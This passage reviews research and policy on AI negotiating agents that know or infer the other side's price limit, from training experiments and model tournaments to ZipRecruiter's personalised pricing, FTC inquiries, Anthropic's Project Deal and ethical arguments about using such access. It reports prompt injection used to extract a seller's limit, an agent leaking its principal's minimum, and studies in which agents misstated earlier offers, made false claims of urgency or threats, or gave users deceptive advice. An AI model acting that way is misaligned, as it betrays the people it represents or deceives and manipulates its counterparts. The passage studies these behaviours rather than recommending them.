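*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* started from the same model and its larger relative Qwen3-14B, but hid each side's limit from the other. Its scenarios use 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon. The seller posts a price, and the two sides then take turns for up to ten rounds. Agents make binding offers through a separate command, which distinguishes them from prices mentioned in conversation. In about 35 percent of scenarios no price suits both sides, so a good agent must sometimes walk away.

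The training had two stages. The models first imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1, with reinforcement learning based on this score:

score = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of surplus

Each term runs from 0 to 1. An agent loses consistency points if, for example, it accepts a worse deal than one it has already refused.

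Imitation raised the 8B buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals with GPT-4.1 from 22 to 41 percent, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 20 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to the score, in which walking away and accepting a loss both earn zero for the last term, while any profitable deal earns something. Reinforcement learning therefore taught the models to close deals. In scenarios with no worthwhile deal, 8B sellers facing GPT-4.1 accepted a loss 4 percent of the time before any training, 0.5 percent after imitation, and 4 percent again after reinforcement learning.

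Closing more deals wasn't necessarily a mistake, though. After imitation, the 14B seller closed 49 percent of the worthwhile deals with GPT-4.1. Sellers trained this way took at most about 68 percent of the surplus in any price range, so this one averaged no more than about 34 percent per negotiation. After reinforcement learning, it closed 99 percent of deals and took 40 percent of the surplus in them, so it averaged about 40 percent per negotiation. That is better than after imitation, but barely better than the 38 percent it averaged before any training.

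The grocery experiment also scored a failed deal as zero, yet its agents became tougher, so the zero score can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that the grocery experiment scored loss-making deals below zero. The opponents probably mattered too, because practice can teach an agent to demand more only if higher demands sometimes succeed, and an untrained 8B model is likely to give in more often than GPT-4.1.

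Bargaining skill also varies widely among general-purpose models that have no special knowledge of their counterpart. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025, run in the same environment, OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 47 percent as buyer and 77 percent as seller, and closed the most deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded quickly enough to reach agreement. Informed agents in the grocery game tended to avoid such bold openings.

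### Capability, provider and patience

Liang and Xu compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The researchers then compared the results with a computed equilibrium.

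Stronger models were much better at avoiding losses. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the weakest tier agreed to contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 percent of the time. The middle tier did so 0.6 percent of the time, and the flagships never did. The buyer lost money in most of these contracts, even though it had the private information. It typically agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. For example, a low-demand buyer that orders 40 units will sell only about 36 on average, because demand sometimes falls short, so it can expect revenue of about $2,160. If it assumes it will sell all 40 and agrees to pay $2,300, it can expect to lose about $140.

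Nearly all of these contracts came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini agreed to a loss-making contract 36 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B did so 20 percent of the time, compared with only 3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same tier. When flagships from different companies faced each other, 3 of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three.

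Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider predicts its share of the surplus better than its capability does. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did better. GPT-5.2 took 52 percent when buying from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini took only 35 percent when buying from GPT-5.2. Across companies, this pattern did not hold. Qwen3-Max is a flagship, but as a seller it kept only 27 percent of the surplus against the other two, compared with 48 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment can't show which part of a provider's training is responsible.

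The patience written into the prompt mattered even more. Both agents knew both discount factors, so the comparison also tests how well they exploit a known weakness. When flagship models from different companies bargained, the buyer took 81 percent of the surplus when its discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 46 percent when the numbers were reversed. The computed equilibrium shares are 91 and 13 percent. The agents exploited an impatient counterpart, but less than they could have, especially when the buyer was the impatient one.

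Liang and Xu calculate that patience accounts for 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share, but the factors in their calculation explain only 15 percent of all the variation and don't include the provider. More convincingly, reversing the discount factors moved the buyer's share by about 35 percentage points, roughly twice the largest shift from swapping the roles of two flagship models.

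The buyers made limited use of their private information. A high-demand buyer has a reason to pose as a low-demand one, because the seller will then expect less revenue to share. A language model classified the agents' written reasoning, and by its count high-demand buyers attempted this in about 14 percent of their turns on average. They attempted it least often when they were impatient, although in equilibrium impatient buyers have the strongest reason to do so.

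### Giving strong models the hidden facts

Zhang and colleagues tested one-way access more directly with their simulated counterpart. A program decides the counterpart's offers based on its hidden price limit, urgency and bargaining stance, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. The researchers first had 13 language models negotiate 1,800 times each without being told these three facts. As a reference, they used the near-optimal strategy of an agent that knows all three.

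The best models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, achieved about 77 and 76 percent of the reference result. GPT-5.5 achieved 67 percent and GPT-4o-mini 22 percent. A simple rule that moved 30 percent of the remaining distance toward its limit with each offer achieved 43 percent. All the models except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95 percent of the worthwhile deals, so the differences among them came mainly from the prices they agreed on.

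Revealing the facts barely helped GPT-4o-mini, but it took Claude Opus 4.7 from falling short of the reference, an approximation of the best strategy, to beating it. Giving Grok 4.20 accurate probabilities for the facts closed 18 percent of its gap to the reference, and revealing the facts themselves closed the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 still had 29 percent of its gap after learning all the facts.

When the facts stayed hidden, the frontier models' estimates of them did not become more accurate over ten rounds. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates, but its profits were average. Every model earned less when the program's messages gave real clues to its stance than when they gave none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages led the agents to concede too much and pressure made them bargain erratically.

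Claude Opus 4.7 got only 28 percent of the surplus as the informed seller in the grocery experiment, so the same model can exploit a known price limit fully in one game and fail to do so in another. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues set the models' reasoning effort to the maximum, whereas Miceli-Barone and colleagues left extended reasoning off for the Claude models to save money. The counterparts also differed. The program's offers can only move towards its own limit, so an agent that knows the limit can profit by waiting, whereas the informed seller in the grocery game faced a copy of itself that usually opened with an offer below the seller's limit. The extra facts about urgency and stance may also have helped. No experiment has yet changed these conditions one at a time.

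The newer models that Erdogan and colleagues tested did not always profit from one-way access in take-it-or-leave-it games, but they do not seem to share the older models' reluctance to demand more. In a separate experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least the asking price. In one condition the agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, while in another they knew the exact values and costs.

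Knowing the exact numbers led sellers to ask for more in all ten models and buyers to offer less in nine. Suppose a buyer values the good at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If each knows the other's number and tries to take most of the surplus, the buyer may bid 50 while the seller asks 70, and they lose a trade worth 40. Such failures reduced the total gain from 95 to 64 percent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 97 to 62 percent for Grok 4.7. Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 94 to 92 percent. Missed trades reduced the gain most in markets where even the least valuable efficient trade offered a large gain. In those markets, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades when they knew the exact numbers.

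## Evidence from real markets

Sellers have long charged students less than other customers, or set different prices in different towns. With personalised pricing, a seller uses data about each customer to estimate the most that customer would pay, and sets that customer's price accordingly. This is the largest real case of one side having an estimate of the other side's limit.

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested the practice with ZipRecruiter, an online service that charges employers a monthly fee to find them suitable job applicants. At the time, small firms paid $99 a month. To register, a firm answered questions about itself and the job, then reached a page that quoted a price and asked for a credit card. For about a month in 2015, the researchers randomly quoted 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices from $19 to $399. Raising the price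 from $99 to $199 cut subscriptions by only a quarter, so ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little.

The researchers used these results to train a model of demand. It draws on 12 of the registration answers, such as the firm's state, the type of job and the benefits on offer, which they coded as 133 yes-or-no variables. For a firm with answers *x*, the model gives

probability of subscribing at price *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*(*x*) + *b*(*x*)*p*))

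Here *a*(*x*) reflects how much the firm wants the service, and *b*(*x*), which is negative, reflects how strongly the price puts it off. ZipRecruiter's most profitable price for that firm is the one that maximises *p* times this probability, since an extra customer costs almost nothing to serve. The table shows the model's predictions per firm that saw a price, including those that didn't subscribe.

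| Pricing | Share of firms subscribing | ZipRecruiter's revenue | Firms' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price ($327) | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised, no ceiling | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, at most $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without a ceiling, personalised prices raised profit by 19 percent and lowered the firms' total gain by 25 percent. Prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, and 63 percent of firms got a price below $327, so a minority with very high quotes bore most of the loss. The firms that got low prices tended to be smaller. Dubé and Misra show that personalised prices would be better on a measure that gives enough extra weight to the buyers with the least to gain.

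However, the 63 percent figure depends on which single price is used for comparison. Every personalised price was above the $99 that firms had been paying. ZipRecruiter soon raised its standard price to $249, and most firms would have paid less at that price too, since the median personalised price was $277.

The combined gain of ZipRecruiter and its customers fell by about $16 per firm, or 12 percent, compared with the single price. A seller that knew each buyer's exact limit would have raised the combined gain, but ZipRecruiter had only an estimate. A firm willing to pay $900 might get a quote of $1,000 and leave, while another willing to pay $200 might get a quote of $150 and subscribe. About as many firms subscribed as at the single price, but those that did valued the service less on average, as in the case Pigou analysed.

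The estimate of the firms' loss is less certain than that of the profit. At $327, a gain of $95 per firm equals about $800 for each firm that subscribed, so the model implies that the average subscriber valued a month of service at more than $1,100. The experiment tested no price above $399, so much of the estimated loss depends on how the model extends the demand curve beyond the data. With the $499 ceiling, which is much closer to the tested prices, the firms' gain fell by only 2 percent and profit still rose by 8 percent.

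Dubé and Misra then tried the prices on new customers. The 1,360 small firms quoted $99 brought in an average of $22.57 each, the 1,430 quoted $249 brought in $37.79, and the 2,485 quoted a personalised price of up to $499 brought in $41.59. Personalised prices earned 10 percent more per firm than the $249 price, close to what the model predicted, but a difference that large could still have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.069). Gains this large may also be unusual. Dubé and Misra cite an earlier estimate by Ben Shiller that pricing by demographic data alone would have raised Netflix's profits by 0.8 percent.

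They also recalculated the prices as if ZipRecruiter could use only some kinds of answers. Buyers did worse than under the best single price in every version, and in several they did even worse than when ZipRecruiter used all the answers. This fits Bergemann and colleagues' theoretical result that the effect on buyers depends on which buyers the seller groups together, not just on how much the seller knows.

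### How common the practice is

Official inquiries have so far revealed more about pricing tools than about their effects. In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered eight companies to describe the pricing tools they supply to other firms. *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (FTC, 2025) summarised documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients in total, from grocery chains to online casinos.

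Some pricing tools can track a shopper's location, past purchases and mouse movements. They could also infer how much the shopper cares about price from actions such as sorting products from least to most expensive. Other tools serve firms that sell to businesses, and can produce a targeted price within milliseconds for a salesperson negotiating a quote.

Several suppliers said that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent or their profit margins by 1 to 4 percent. These are sellers' claims about their own products, and margins can rise without higher prices if costs fall. FTC staff had not yet established the effect on prices, and some suppliers denied that their tools set individual prices. The FTC acknowledged in its press release that all the examples of targeted pricing were hypothetical, because it had to protect trade secrets. The findings are therefore good evidence that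 such tools exist and have many clients, but weak evidence that shoppers pay more because of them.

The commissioners split 3–2 over publication. Ferguson, who dissented and now chairs the FTC, argued that the staff should have finished the study first. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the full report had still not appeared when the FTC proposed a policy on personalised pricing in August 2026.

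On October 28, 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a second inquiry, into companies that set prices themselves. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) lists Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Each has 45 days from receiving its order to explain how it sets prices, so the answers are not due until mid-December. The FTC has not accused any of them of breaking the law.

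The inquiry also covers pay. Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that Ferguson wants to know whether firms use personal data to work out the lowest pay a worker will accept. That data could include a driver's record of accepting earlier offers. If a driver regularly takes $8 trips, the company may infer that it doesn't need to offer $10.

The House Oversight Committee (2026), which began its own investigation in March, wrote that shoppers find it hard to know whether a changing price reflects supply and demand or an estimate of the most they would pay. This uncertainty helps sellers, because buyers who don't suspect such an estimate have no reason to stay away or disguise themselves.

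### Why a posted price favours the informed side

A posted price is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so ZipRecruiter's customers couldn't propose a different price. In theory, a patient customer who could make counteroffers would keep about half the surplus, even if the seller knew the most the customer would pay.

Companies with many customers can also refuse to haggle more credibly than an individual seller. If ZipRecruiter gave one firm a discount for complaining, others would have a reason to complain too. Customers also may not know that a quote is personalized. ZipRecruiter didn't publish its prices, and Dubé and Misra expected that most customers would never learn that quotes differed. Customers who don't know this can't object to it as unfair, much as the responders in Croson's experiment couldn't judge an offer properly without knowing the total.

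Concerns about fairness still limited what the seller charged. ZipRecruiter's managers were unlikely to consider charging more than $499, mainly because they thought higher prices might create ill will. The model's recommended prices for some firms were well above that, so the managers gave up part of the predicted profit.

A seller also loses some of its advantage if it responds to refusals with discounts. In one of the FTC's hypothetical examples, a pharmacy sends discount codes to people who rarely buy, but not to its regular customers, because they would buy anyway. A regular customer who discovers this can stop buying for a while and wait for a code. The pharmacy is then making repeated offers, and a patient buyer can do very well against such a seller. A cheaper rival also limits what the seller can charge.

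Sellers also use personal information when they haggle. Dubé and Misra cite a 2004 study by the economist John List, who found that dealers in sports cards used a customer's minority status to infer what the customer would pay. The study didn't examine how much the dealers gained by doing this, so it can't show whether the same information is worth less in haggling than in setting a posted price.

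### A market run by agents

Project Deal, the office market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, is closer to a negotiation between AI agents. Each of the 69 participating employees had $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting them. The 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

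Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, but nobody knew which until they had rated the results of all four.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so each difference was roughly a fifth of a typical price. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one market, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38 in another. Some of the price difference may come from Opus choosing better trading partners,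 since the agents chose whom to deal with.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, while people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These people could compare results from all four markets, whereas someone using an agent in real life would see only one set of deals and would be even less likely to realise that a better agent could have got better ones.

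Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews explained nearly all of the gap. Buyers who gave them didn't pay less.

The experiment varied how capable the agents were, not what they knew about each other's wishes. We can't tell from the prices whether Opus was better at guessing how far a counterpart would go or just opened higher and conceded less. Both models also came from the same company, and Liang and Xu's simulations suggest that the stronger model does not reliably get more when the two sides use different companies' models. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some asked their agents to be nice, so strangers with more money at stake might have bargained differently.

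### Limits that agents and users give away

An agent often needs to know its user's limit to represent the user well. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. An agent that doesn't know about the $1,000 limit may walk away from a good deal at $700.

In Project Deal, an agent acting for an employee called Rowan published such a number. It advertised for a bicycle and said it had "up to $100" to spend, which was Rowan's entire budget. The seller's agent asked for $75, Rowan's offered $55, and they settled on $65. The disclosure did no obvious harm, although a more demanding seller might have started near $100. It may also have revealed little, because every participant had received the same budget.

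Because Claude served both sides of this market, its interviews collected sellers' lowest prices as well as what buyers would pay. Anthropic reports no case of one side's answers reaching the other side's agent, so the market doesn't show what happens when a provider uses such information.

Users can also reveal how much they would pay when they share information for another purpose. ZipRecruiter asked employers about their jobs to find them suitable applicants, and the same answers helped predict how much each employer would pay. An employer could have lied to get a lower price, but would then have received less suitable applicants.

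### Buying from suppliers

Some large firms already let software negotiate with their suppliers. Liang and Xu write that Walmart uses language-model agents from Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. The agents handle what buyers call tail spend, the many small contracts that are not worth a human negotiator's time. Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit offer similar services to large buyers such as Boeing and BP. On Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace, an agent called FishBargain negotiates for individual sellers.

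There is much less evidence on how these systems divide the gains. Liang and Xu cite Pactum's own website for Walmart's use of the agents. Erdogan and colleagues cite a 2022 article by van Hoek and colleagues on Walmart's automated negotiations, so the practice is older than today's leading models. Both teams ran their experiments in simulated markets, and neither independently evaluated Pactum's system.

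Simulations may also be a poor guide to how commercial systems behave. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the safeguards these systems usually have, such as approval rules, cost-checking databases and a final decision by a person. These safeguards could prevent the loss-making contracts that weaker models accepted in their experiment. A cost database might also give the buyer's agent a good idea of a supplier's limit, making the negotiation a case of one-way access.

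Even with reliable figures on a buyer's savings, a researcher couldn't tell who gained. Suppose a retailer gets 3 percent off in return for paying 30 days sooner. A supplier short of cash may be better off, while one with plenty of cash may have accepted only to keep the customer. To tell these cases apart, the researcher would need to know what each supplier would have accepted.

None of these sources isolates the effect of one-way access between AI agents. ZipRecruiter's experiment compared a seller that used its knowledge of buyers with one that didn't, but the buyers couldn't bargain. In Project Deal both sides could bargain, but Anthropic didn't give either side's agents the other's limits. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving one side's agent the other side's limit in a random half of real negotiations between agents, then comparing prices and the number of failed deals.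 They would also have to decide whether to tell the other side, which might bargain differently or refuse to take part if it knew about the access.

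## Whether using such access is wrong or unsafe

An agent that learns the other side's limit may fail to profit from it, as many language models did. Whether it should try is a separate question. To find out what negotiators consider acceptable, researchers have mostly asked business students.

The most widely used questionnaire is the 16-item SINS scale, which comes from *Extending and testing a five factor model* (Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue, 2000). MBA students rated 30 questionable tactics from 1 to 7 by how appropriate they seemed. The researchers then grouped the tactics that the same students tended to accept or reject together. This produced five groups: tough but traditional bargaining, misrepresentation, false promises, attacks on the opponent's network of colleagues, and improper information gathering. The mediator Phyllis Pollack reports in *How SINS ful Are You?* that the sample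 was 762 first-year students with an average age of 26.5 and about four years of work experience.

Pollack's example of improper information gathering is using a relationship to learn exactly how much the other side would pay to settle. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication, quotes an item about paying friends and contacts to find out the other side's position. In both examples, the objection is to the method, and neither covers a negotiator who works out the other side's limit by listening carefully.

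In an earlier survey by Lewicki and Robinson, students judged some tactics much more acceptable than others. According to Ohio State University's *MBA Students Have Clear Ideas Of What Is Ethical In Negotiations* (1998), 1,056 students at Ohio State and Harvard rated opening with a demand far above what they hoped to get at an average of 5.84 out of 7, and deliberately misrepresenting facts at 1.99. They accepted bluffing about the deal they would take, but not bribery.

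These standards depend partly on who the opponent is. Cambridge Judge Business School's *More or less ethical* (2015) describes a study in which 389 Americans and 421 Chinese rated how likely they would be to use 16 questionable tactics. The Americans' average rating was 2.75 out of 7 against an American counterpart and 3.00 against a Chinese one. Improper information gathering was among the tactics that accounted for the rise.

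People also seem to accept more deception from an agent negotiating for them than from themselves. Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, adapted the SINS scale for software negotiators and gave it to 741 Americans. Approval of deceptive tactics averaged 3.86 out of 7 among people who imagined negotiating in person and 4.17 among those who imagined programming an agent to do it, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both groups accepted withholding information (5.09) much more readily than misrepresentation (3.69). In a later experiment, people who had just faced a tough automated bargainer became more willing to let their own agent deceive, although that bargainer had not deceived them.

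But people may be stricter about machines that act for someone else. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US to judge ways of splitting money, and paid them a bonus for matching the most common answer. When the recipient could not refuse, participants judged an offer less appropriate if a language model had made it on someone's behalf than if a person had. When the recipient could refuse, participants found it more acceptable to reject a machine's offer than a person's.

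Neither study included a question about an agent that can see its counterpart's value model. Mell and colleagues' questionnaire has no items on information gathering, so the case for or against such access must rest mainly on argument.

### Access without consent

One argument against using the other side's limit has three premises:

1. A party's limit is private, and the party may decide who learns it.
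2. Using someone's private information against them without their consent wrongs them.
3. The informed side learned the limit without consent.

The premise about use is too broad. A market trader who sees a customer return to the stall three times learns something about the customer's limit without permission, and few people would blame the trader for refusing to lower the price. So it must matter how the informed side learned the limit.

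If the agent inferred the limit from the counterpart's offers, the counterpart chose to make those offers and knew the other side would draw conclusions from them. That is a kind of consent, but only to conclusions the counterpart could reasonably expect. In Rani's insurance example, a human salesperson might have guessed Alice was near her limit, but a prediction program could usually estimate a budget like hers much more closely. Someone who doesn't know such programs exist has not consented to bargaining against one.

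Leaks are harder to judge. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a buyer asks the agent selling a used car for the seller's minimum, and the agent replies "$12,000". The buyer only asked, and the agent answered freely, but the seller wanted the figure withheld and never consented to sharing it.

Theft is the clearest case, such as when a buyer hides a command in a message to make the seller's agent reveal the seller's limit, a trick called prompt injection. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for users, includes such attacks. This interferes with the seller's agent, much like paying the seller's friends to reveal the limit. The argument from consent is therefore strong against using a stolen limit but weak against ordinary inference.

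### Unfair advantage in a deal that helps both

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer described exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and argued that it can happen even when both sides agree to a deal and gain from it. He considered a price fair if informed and unpressured people would reach it in a competitive market, where a seller can't profit from one buyer's special need.

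Suppose a certain bicycle usually sells for $60. One buyer needs it by tomorrow morning and would pay up to $100. The seller's agent knows this and asks $95. The buyer agrees and is $5 better off than with no deal. By Wertheimer's standard the deal is still exploitative, because the seller uses the buyer's need to get $35 more than the fair price.

A defender of the seller can correctly reply that the objection is to how the seller uses the buyer's limit, not to knowing it. A seller who asked for $95 on a lucky guess would take just as much, and one who knew the limit but asked for $60 would take no unfair advantage. Knowing the limit still makes overcharging much safer, since a seller who asks every customer for $95 will lose most of them.

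Wertheimer also took seriously a more difficult reply. The seller could have kept the bicycle without wronging anyone, and the buyer would then have been $5 worse off. It seems odd that a deal that benefits both people could be worse than a permissible refusal. Anyone who objects to the $95 price has to hold that making a deal creates a duty to share the gains fairly. Many people do seem to believe this. Responders in ultimatum games give up money to punish a stingy proposer, though they would presumably not resent a stranger who never made them an offer.

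The market standard also cannot be applied where there is no competitive market. A firm negotiating with the only supplier of a custom part has no usual price for comparison. An equal split of the surplus is one alternative, but calculating it requires both parties' limits, so a seller who wanted to be fair in this sense would need access to the buyer's limit.

### Deception

Another argument is that access makes deception easier, and deception is wrong. The evidence that access makes deception easier is mixed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that informed agents misled their counterparts, but sellers who didn't know the buyer's limit were about as misleading. Only training for profit made the informed agents clearly less honest.

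A stronger version of the argument is that one-way access stops the less informed side from defending itself by bluffing, while the informed side can still bluff. In ordinary bargaining, both sides can bluff about their limits, and each discounts what the other says.

People usually excuse bluffing by saying that everyone does it. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which US states have adopted with variations, forbid lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to other people (Rule 4.1). Under the official comment, however, a statement about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily doesn't count as one, because negotiators don't take such statements literally. A buyer who doesn't know about the seller's access has accepted that convention on the false assumption that both sides are equally uninformed.

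Even this convention would not cover every lie an informed agent might tell. "I have no idea what you can afford" is a false statement about what the agent knows, not about the deal it would accept. Silence is harder to condemn, although the law sometimes penalises it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* cites a 1990 Colorado case about an employer's duty to disclose shaky finances to a job applicant, which led to damages of $250,000. But an applicant needs that information to judge what the job is worth. A buyer can judge what rice is worth without knowing that the seller has seen the buyer's limit, although knowing this would probably change how the buyer bargains.

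### Skill, loyalty and shared gains

Defenders of access can point out that good negotiators have always tried to learn the other side's limit. Schweitzer (2005) distinguishes playing aggressively within the rules from deliberately breaking them, and cites a textbook that treats "discovering the other party's resistance point" as a fundamental strategy, separate from hardball tactics.

This argument defends the aim, but not every way of achieving it. A buyer can resist a perceptive seller by keeping a straight face or making less regular concessions, but neither helps if the seller has a copy of the buyer's instructions. However, people accept inequalities of skill that can be just as costly. In Project Deal, the stronger agent got better prices without being given the other side's limit. If that is fair, the objection to access can't simply be that one side had an advantage the other could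 do little about.

Another defence of using such access is that the agent owes loyalty to its principal, the person it acts for. It must get the principal the best deal it can by permitted means, so if it ignores what it knows about the counterpart's limit, it gives away the principal's money. But this defence doesn't show that using the information is permitted. If it would be wrong for the principal to use a stolen document, it would also be wrong to have an agent use it on the principal's behalf.

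Agents also do things in their users' names that don't benefit the users. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In some, one agent had only written instructions, while in others it could consult a user, played by another language model. Being able to consult a user raised that side's payout by an average of 13.7 percent, but also roughly doubled the rate of misconduct towards the counterpart, such as misstating earlier offers or threatening to turn to other buyers when the game had none.

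Pan and colleagues found no correlation between misconduct and payouts, so loyalty to the user does not seem to excuse the misconduct. When the simulated user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra payout disappeared but the misconduct continued. The better deals apparently came from what users told their agents, especially at the start.

Finally, knowledge can help both sides, but this is a better argument for access to priorities than for access to limits. In the earlier example of price and delivery, the buyer could use the seller's priorities to propose a deal that was better for both, but could use the seller's limit to take the seller's whole gain. Knowing limits does help both sides when they would otherwise miss a deal, although they may need to know only that a deal is possible.

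### A misdirected email

Suppose a buyer's lawyer writes "We can go up to $2 million for the warehouse" and accidentally sends it to the seller's lawyer instead of the buyer. Under Model Rule 4.4(b), the seller's lawyer must promptly notify the sender if they know, or reasonably should know, that the message was sent by mistake. The rule doesn't itself require the lawyer to return the message or forbid using it, and the comments leave those questions to other law and the lawyer's judgement. California is stricter about privileged documents, such as confidential messages between lawyer and client. A lawyer there must stop reading once it is clear that the document is privileged.

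A buyer who is notified that the seller has seen their limit can look for another warehouse, refuse anything above an equal split or withdraw. The seller then loses the secrecy that made access so profitable in the example of the buyer who had to travel. The notification rule also limits the argument from loyalty, because the seller's lawyer has to notify the buyer's lawyer even if the seller would gain from silence.

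The Model Rules govern lawyers, not traders or their software, but the reasoning behind them fits an AI agent well. The agent did nothing wrong by receiving the email, but if it says nothing and raises its price to $1.95 million, it benefits from a mistake that the buyer has had no chance to correct. Unlike a lawyer, the agent can also forget what it read, because its operator could delete the message and let a fresh copy continue the negotiation.

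### A limit inferred from offers

Now suppose the buyer offers $1.6 million, then $1.8 million, $1.9 million and $1.95 million. Each increase is half the previous one, which suggests a limit of $2 million. The seller's agent has learned the same number as in the email, but the buyer meant the seller to see these offers and could have made different ones. There is no mistake to report, and the seller deceives no one by working out the limit. Using this inference seems acceptable, although a price far above what similar warehouses cost could still be exploitative.

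The judgement changes if the agent also uses data from outside the negotiation, such as the buyer's bank balance or searches on another website. The buyer didn't provide that information as part of the bargaining and can't protect it by making offers more carefully. Much of the personalised pricing that the FTC is investigating would rely on such data.

### One provider for both sides

Claude acted for both buyers and sellers in Project Deal. Two copies of a model can work from separate instructions, so the problem arises only if the provider lets the seller's copy see what the buyer told the buyer's copy.

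The buyer would then have a stronger complaint than in the email case, because the buyer revealed the limit in confidence, to get help, and the helper passed it on. The provider also cannot appeal to loyalty, because it owes loyalty to the buyer as well. The Model Rules forbid a lawyer to use a client's information to the client's disadvantage without informed consent (Rule 1.8). Under the comments to Rule 1.7, a lawyer may not represent several parties to a negotiation if their interests are fundamentally antagonistic, but may if their interests are generally aligned.

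By that standard, joint representation is poorly suited to haggling over the price of rice and better suited to a contract with many terms to trade. Consent could also matter, for example if two people willingly tell one agent their limits so that it can propose a fair price. A sentence buried in a provider's terms of service would be much weaker evidence of consent.

### Small losses for many people

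An agent could respect all these constraints in each negotiation and still contribute to harm across a market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways that groups of AI agents may fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists unequal information among seven factors that make such failures more likely.

A company whose agents bargain with millions of people can profit from amounts too small for any one person to notice. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues simulated sales between consumers' and merchants' agents. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more than when the agents were equally capable. On purchases of $5,000 a year, that would be $100. *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports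 that simulated users with high budgets paid 10 percent more for the same products than those with low budgets.

These losses have been measured only in simulations, where they came from weaker agents and larger budgets. The best evidence about sellers who estimate customers' limits is still Dubé and Misra's study of ZipRecruiter, which used a model to predict customers' losses. Large losses to agents that know people's limits are so far only predicted.

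### Pressure on known weaknesses

A detailed model of what a person values may also show what they are anxious about. If a landlord's agent knows that a family must move out of their current home by Friday, it can invent a rival tenant on Thursday. This lie would distort the family's judgement, whereas a high price only tests how much they are willing to pay.

Language models can both apply such pressure and give in to it. Pan and colleagues recorded agents making false claims of urgency, and *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* gives an example of an agent that immediately accepts when told "Take $11,500 or I walk." But Pan and colleagues found no link between misconduct and payouts in their games, which is a reason not to assume that pressure works. Their agents also had no list of the counterpart's weaknesses, so the experiments did not test manipulation designed around a person's value model,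 which could be more effective.

### Agents with divided loyalties

The company that supplies a buyer's agent may have its own interest in the price. For example, a marketplace that earns a commission makes more money when buyers pay more. In a master's thesis that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Voo (2026) studied people who took negotiating advice from an assistant set up to undermine them. The participants consistently failed to detect the deception. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage either, although nobody was trying to deceive them.

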